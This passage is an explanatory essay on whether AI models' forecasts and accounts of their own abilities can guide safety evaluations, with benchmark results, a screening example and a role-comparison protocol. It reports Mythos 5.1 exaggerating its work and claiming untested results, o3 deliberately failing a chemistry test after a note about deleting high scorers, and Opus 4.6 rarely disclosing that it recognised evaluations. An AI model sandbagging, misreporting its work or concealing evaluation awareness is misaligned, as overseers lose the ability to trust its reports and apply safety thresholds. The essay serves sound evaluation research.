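The system card includes a test related to the last of these, in which a model answers factual questions from memory or abstains. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. This is a task score because Anthropic checked the answers and did not have to rely on the model's own claims.

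Anthropic does use self-reports to assess the model's welfare, by interviewing it about its circumstances. In these interviews, the concern Mythos 5.1 raised most often was that its self-reports might be positive only because of its training. Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, but Mythos 5 was commenting on a document about another model, so this wasn't a self-report either.

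A model's account of its own work can be badly wrong. Anthropic's staff found that Mythos 5.1 often "exaggerates the completeness of its work" and presents easily checked guesses as facts. In one coding session, an early version wrote two strategies for a game's computer opponent and reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. An evaluator who asked this model why a program had failed would need to check its explanation against a record of its actions.

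### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Giving a model a role changes its prompt, so it matters whether models can predict how such changes will affect them. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, from August 2026, describes a test of this. The researchers sample several answers to an original prompt and several to an edited one. In a separate conversation, they show the model both prompts and ask whether the edit would change its answer. The prediction is right if it matches whether the model's most common answer changed.

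In one example, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. An edited version of the problem adds a note giving Alex's recorded weight as 497 pounds, which is one pound too low. With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3. All three had predicted that the note would make no difference because they would rely on the arithmetic. Only Opus's prediction was right, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge because the other two models gave the same prediction and reason. All three may simply have described what a careful solver would do.

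The benchmark has nine tasks of this general kind, covering mathematics, coding, safety and fairness. The one closest to a claim about ability asks how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. If the model predicts $r$ and its actual share of correct answers is $g$, its score and skill are

$$s = 1-(r-g)^2, \qquad \text{skill} = s - b,$$

where $b$ is the score of a simple rule that always predicts the model's average accuracy. The subtraction is necessary because the raw score is generous. Opus 4.7 gave itself a 60% chance on one question and got it wrong all five times, but its raw score was still $1-0.6^2=0.64$.

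DeepSeek-V3.1 did best of the 18 models across all nine tasks, with an average skill of 0.147, where the maximum is 1. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train three smaller models on a mixture of the tasks, with questions from about 100 other datasets. The table shows their skill before and after training.

| Model | All tasks: before | All tasks: after | Own accuracy: before | Own accuracy: after | Effect of an edit: before | Effect of an edit: after |
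|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | −0.048 | 0.026 | −0.107 | −0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | −0.028 | −0.003 | −0.068 | −0.089 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | 0.012 | −0.044 | 0.082 | −0.027 |

Average skill rose in all three models, but GPT-OSS-20B got worse at predicting both its own accuracy and the effect of an edit. It improved most at recalling the confidence it had stated earlier. Training only on the accuracy question didn't help much either, and left all three models slightly below zero on that question.

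A forecast with a skill near zero can still be useful, because the simple rule it is compared with already uses the model's average accuracy. An evaluator who hasn't run the test doesn't know that average, so even a rough forecast of it could be informative. However, the accuracy question usually included the correct answer. When the researchers hid it, the average raw score of six leading models fell from 0.789 to 0.759. An evaluator asking about a new problem may not have an answer to include.

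Part of the improvement after training came from better formatting. The scorer gave no credit for replies it couldn't parse, and training made such replies less common. Better predictions accounted for 88% of the rise in Qwen's raw score, but only 45% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-OSS's.

Some gains transferred to new tasks, but training on one task sometimes hurt performance on others. When the researchers trained Llama only to identify which part of a prompt most affected its answer, its skill at choosing which of three edits would change the answer rose from −0.058 to 0.148. Training directly on that second task raised it only to 0.068. But when they trained Qwen to recall its stated confidence, its skill at predicting features of its own output fell from 0.050 to −0.150. Training on long agent conversations improved Llama's and GPT-OSS's benchmark results but worsened Qwen's. After ordinary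 fine-tuning on examples, Llama produced gibberish on some other tasks.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a clearer success. Two models trained to predict the effects of prompt edits became substantially better at predicting whether they would change an answer if a hint were removed from the prompt, a question they had not trained on. Just instructing a model to predict itself seems to achieve less. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), researchers asked models to find a small edit that would change their decision, and told them to imagine their own response before choosing the edit. The models did so, but the overall results hardly changed.

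### Predicting a model's scores without asking it

A forecast can be accurate without drawing on anything the model knows about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* tests this by comparing a model's predictions about itself with other ways of making the same prediction. Its 12 entries include Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are the correlations with measured performance across the subjects of a capability test:

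| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the test | 0.06 |
| The model, shown the exact questions | 0.43 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.40 |
| Other models' measured scores | 0.83 |

Asking a model about itself worked about as well as asking it about AI in general, and much less well than looking up other models' scores. Models mostly do poorly on the same subjects. Only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to a particular model, so self-knowledge could add little.

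Self-knowledge may help more with other kinds of prediction. In the self-modeling study, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B were each better than the other at predicting how often edits would change their own answers (0.129 against 0.067 for Qwen's answers, and 0.125 against 0.085 for GPT-OSS's). But Qwen also predicted Llama's answers better than Llama did, so general capability may matter as much as a model's access to its own workings.

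Predictions based on other models' scores can also rank subjects in the right order, and so correlate well with a new model's actual scores, while being far too high or too low. If the new model is much stronger than its predecessors, for example, these predictions may correctly place chemistry as its weakest subject but greatly underestimate its chemistry score. Asking the model might help, provided its answer doesn't depend on the role it is playing.

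### How a role can cancel a test

Suppose an evaluator has 100 difficult hacking tasks that are expensive to run. To save money, the evaluator first asks the model what share it expects to solve, and skips the test if the answer is below 20%. Suppose also that the model would solve 30 of the tasks whichever of two roles it plays.

| | Assistant | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 35% | 15% |
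| Actual success | 30% | 30% |
| Error in the prediction, in points | +5 | −15 |
| Decision | Run the test | Skip the test |
| Score on record | 30% | None |

The role changes the model's prediction by 20 points without changing its ability, but that change determines whether evaluators run the test. If the model's forecast in the assistant role is too high, they run the test and correct the error, but if its forecast in the novice role is too low, they skip the test and never discover the error.

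The novice's 15% might be a sensible estimate of what a human novice could do, but an evaluator would then be wrong to treat it as a forecast about the model. A developer who wanted to avoid an inconvenient test could also choose the novice role on purpose, and the model wouldn't have to hide anything.

A different cut-off would change the result but wouldn't fix the method. Both forecasts would lead to a test if the cut-off were 10%, and neither would if it were 40%, although the assistant's forecast was nearly right. If the model could solve 55 tasks with better tools and prompts, even the assistant's forecast would be 20 points below the model's elicited capability.

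The evaluator could ask in several roles and use the highest forecast, which would be 35% here. That protects against one unusually modest role, but not against a model that underestimates itself in all of them. Testing a random sample of the skipped areas would help with this. Suppose the evaluator skips 40 areas, and the forecasts are seriously too low in 10 of them. If the evaluator then tests 8 of the 40 at random, the chance of missing all 10 is

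$$\frac{30}{40}\times\frac{29}{39}\times\cdots\times\frac{23}{33}\approx 0.08,$$

so the check would find at least one bad forecast about 92% of the time. It would still leave most of the others untested.

### A protocol for comparing roles

An evaluator who wants to use a model's forecasts should first measure how much they depend on the role:

1. Choose about 200 tasks of varied difficulty and use the same ones in four conditions: no assigned role, a role unrelated to ability, an expert and a novice.
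2. Ask for the chance of success on each task in its own conversation, without requesting an answer. Turn extended reasoning off if possible, as Barkan and colleagues did.
3. State whose ability the question is about. One version should ask about the answers the model will give in its current role, and another about the same model with no assigned role. Both should specify the tools and time available.
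4. Write five wordings of each question and ask each one at least twice, to separate the effect of phrasing from chance variation.
5. Have the model attempt every task several times in every condition, in new conversations. Count refusals, "I don't know" and unreadable replies separately from wrong answers.
6. Estimate elicited capability with the best prompts and tools available and, where possible, with further training, which worked better than prompting in the auditing game by Taylor and colleagues.

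The forecasts alone would take 200 × 4 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 16,000 short replies. Asking about ten tasks at a time, as Xu and colleagues did, would cut this to 1,600, but the evaluator could no longer tell which tasks the model predicted it would fail.

The main result is the role's effect on the forecast minus its effect on the success rate. This is the overplacement score that Xu and colleagues used, except that here the forecast and the success rate both describe the model in its current role. If the assistant in the screening example stands for the condition with no assigned role, the novice's result is $(15-35)-(30-30)=-20$ points.

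The forecast about the model with no assigned role needs a separate comparison. It should be the same in all four conditions because it is always about the model without a role. If it falls when the model plays a novice, the evaluator can't use it for screening in that role, whether the model has lowered its estimate of itself or is just staying in character.

The evaluator should also predict the results from other models' scores on the same tasks. If the model's forecasts don't make that prediction more accurate, there is little reason to collect them.

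Evaluators can test an agent's decisions as well as its numerical estimates of its own ability. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses a "Delegate Game", in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. Most of the recent models tested had limited success. Running the game in each role would show whether a model passes on more questions it could have answered when it plays a novice, and whether it keeps more questions it gets wrong when it plays an expert.

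### Self-report and safety thresholds

The main argument for using self-reports is that they save time. A forecast takes seconds, while METR had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1. Good tests are also running out. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already passed the highest human scores on many of them. Even a weak forecast could help an evaluator choose among the remaining options. For example, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated how many open conjectures it could solve, but it was more often right about the ones it rated most highly.

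A model's explanations can be informative even when its numerical estimates are poor. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that reading a model's explanation of an answer helped people and other models predict how it would respond to a changed question, though the benefit depended on the type of change. In another trial, the *Self-Modeling* researchers asked models about their own vulnerabilities and gave the replies to an automated auditor, which then tried to make the models misbehave. The replies made the auditor slightly more successful with some open models, and the researchers recommend checking such reports before acting on them.

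Safety thresholds need stronger evidence than a model's own account of its abilities. *Evaluation Awareness*, by O'Brien, explains that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all link decisions about deployment and safeguards to thresholds that evaluations inform. A model with a reason to look weak could forecast a lower score than it expects. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which a hidden note told OpenAI's o3 that developers would delete high-scoring models. The model worked out the right answers and then submitted enough wrong ones to fail. Forecasting a low score would have been easier, because the model wouldn't have needed to choose wrong answers.

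Models can also leave out what an evaluator most needs to know. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to O'Brien. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew was false when instructed to in a system prompt and when it judged the harm to be low. A model may consider playing a novice equally harmless, even when its answer determines whether a safety test takes place.

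Developers already rely on opinions when they apply their thresholds, so one could object that a model's opinion of itself should count too. Anthropic gave most weight to its staff's experience with Mythos 5.1, and staff can also misjudge a model. But they had seen it succeed and fail at real work, and their view of it doesn't change with a line in its system prompt. Anthropic could also compare their view with benchmark scores. A model's forecast would need a similar record of accuracy, and the evaluator can only build one by running the tests the forecast is supposed to replace.

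A reasonable rule is that evaluators may add tests because of a model's forecast of its own abilities, but never remove them. If a model says it could probably carry out a dangerous task, evaluators should test whether it can. They should still run the planned tests if it says it couldn't, and should not count that forecast as evidence that the model is below a threshold.

When an agent has to decide whether to carry on or ask for help, overestimating its abilities is riskier than underestimating them, because it may damage a system it doesn't understand rather than just waste someone's time. Most models already overestimate their chances of success, and an expert role tends to raise their stated confidence further. A developer who gives an agent that role should therefore set fixed points at which it must stop for approval, however confident it says it is.
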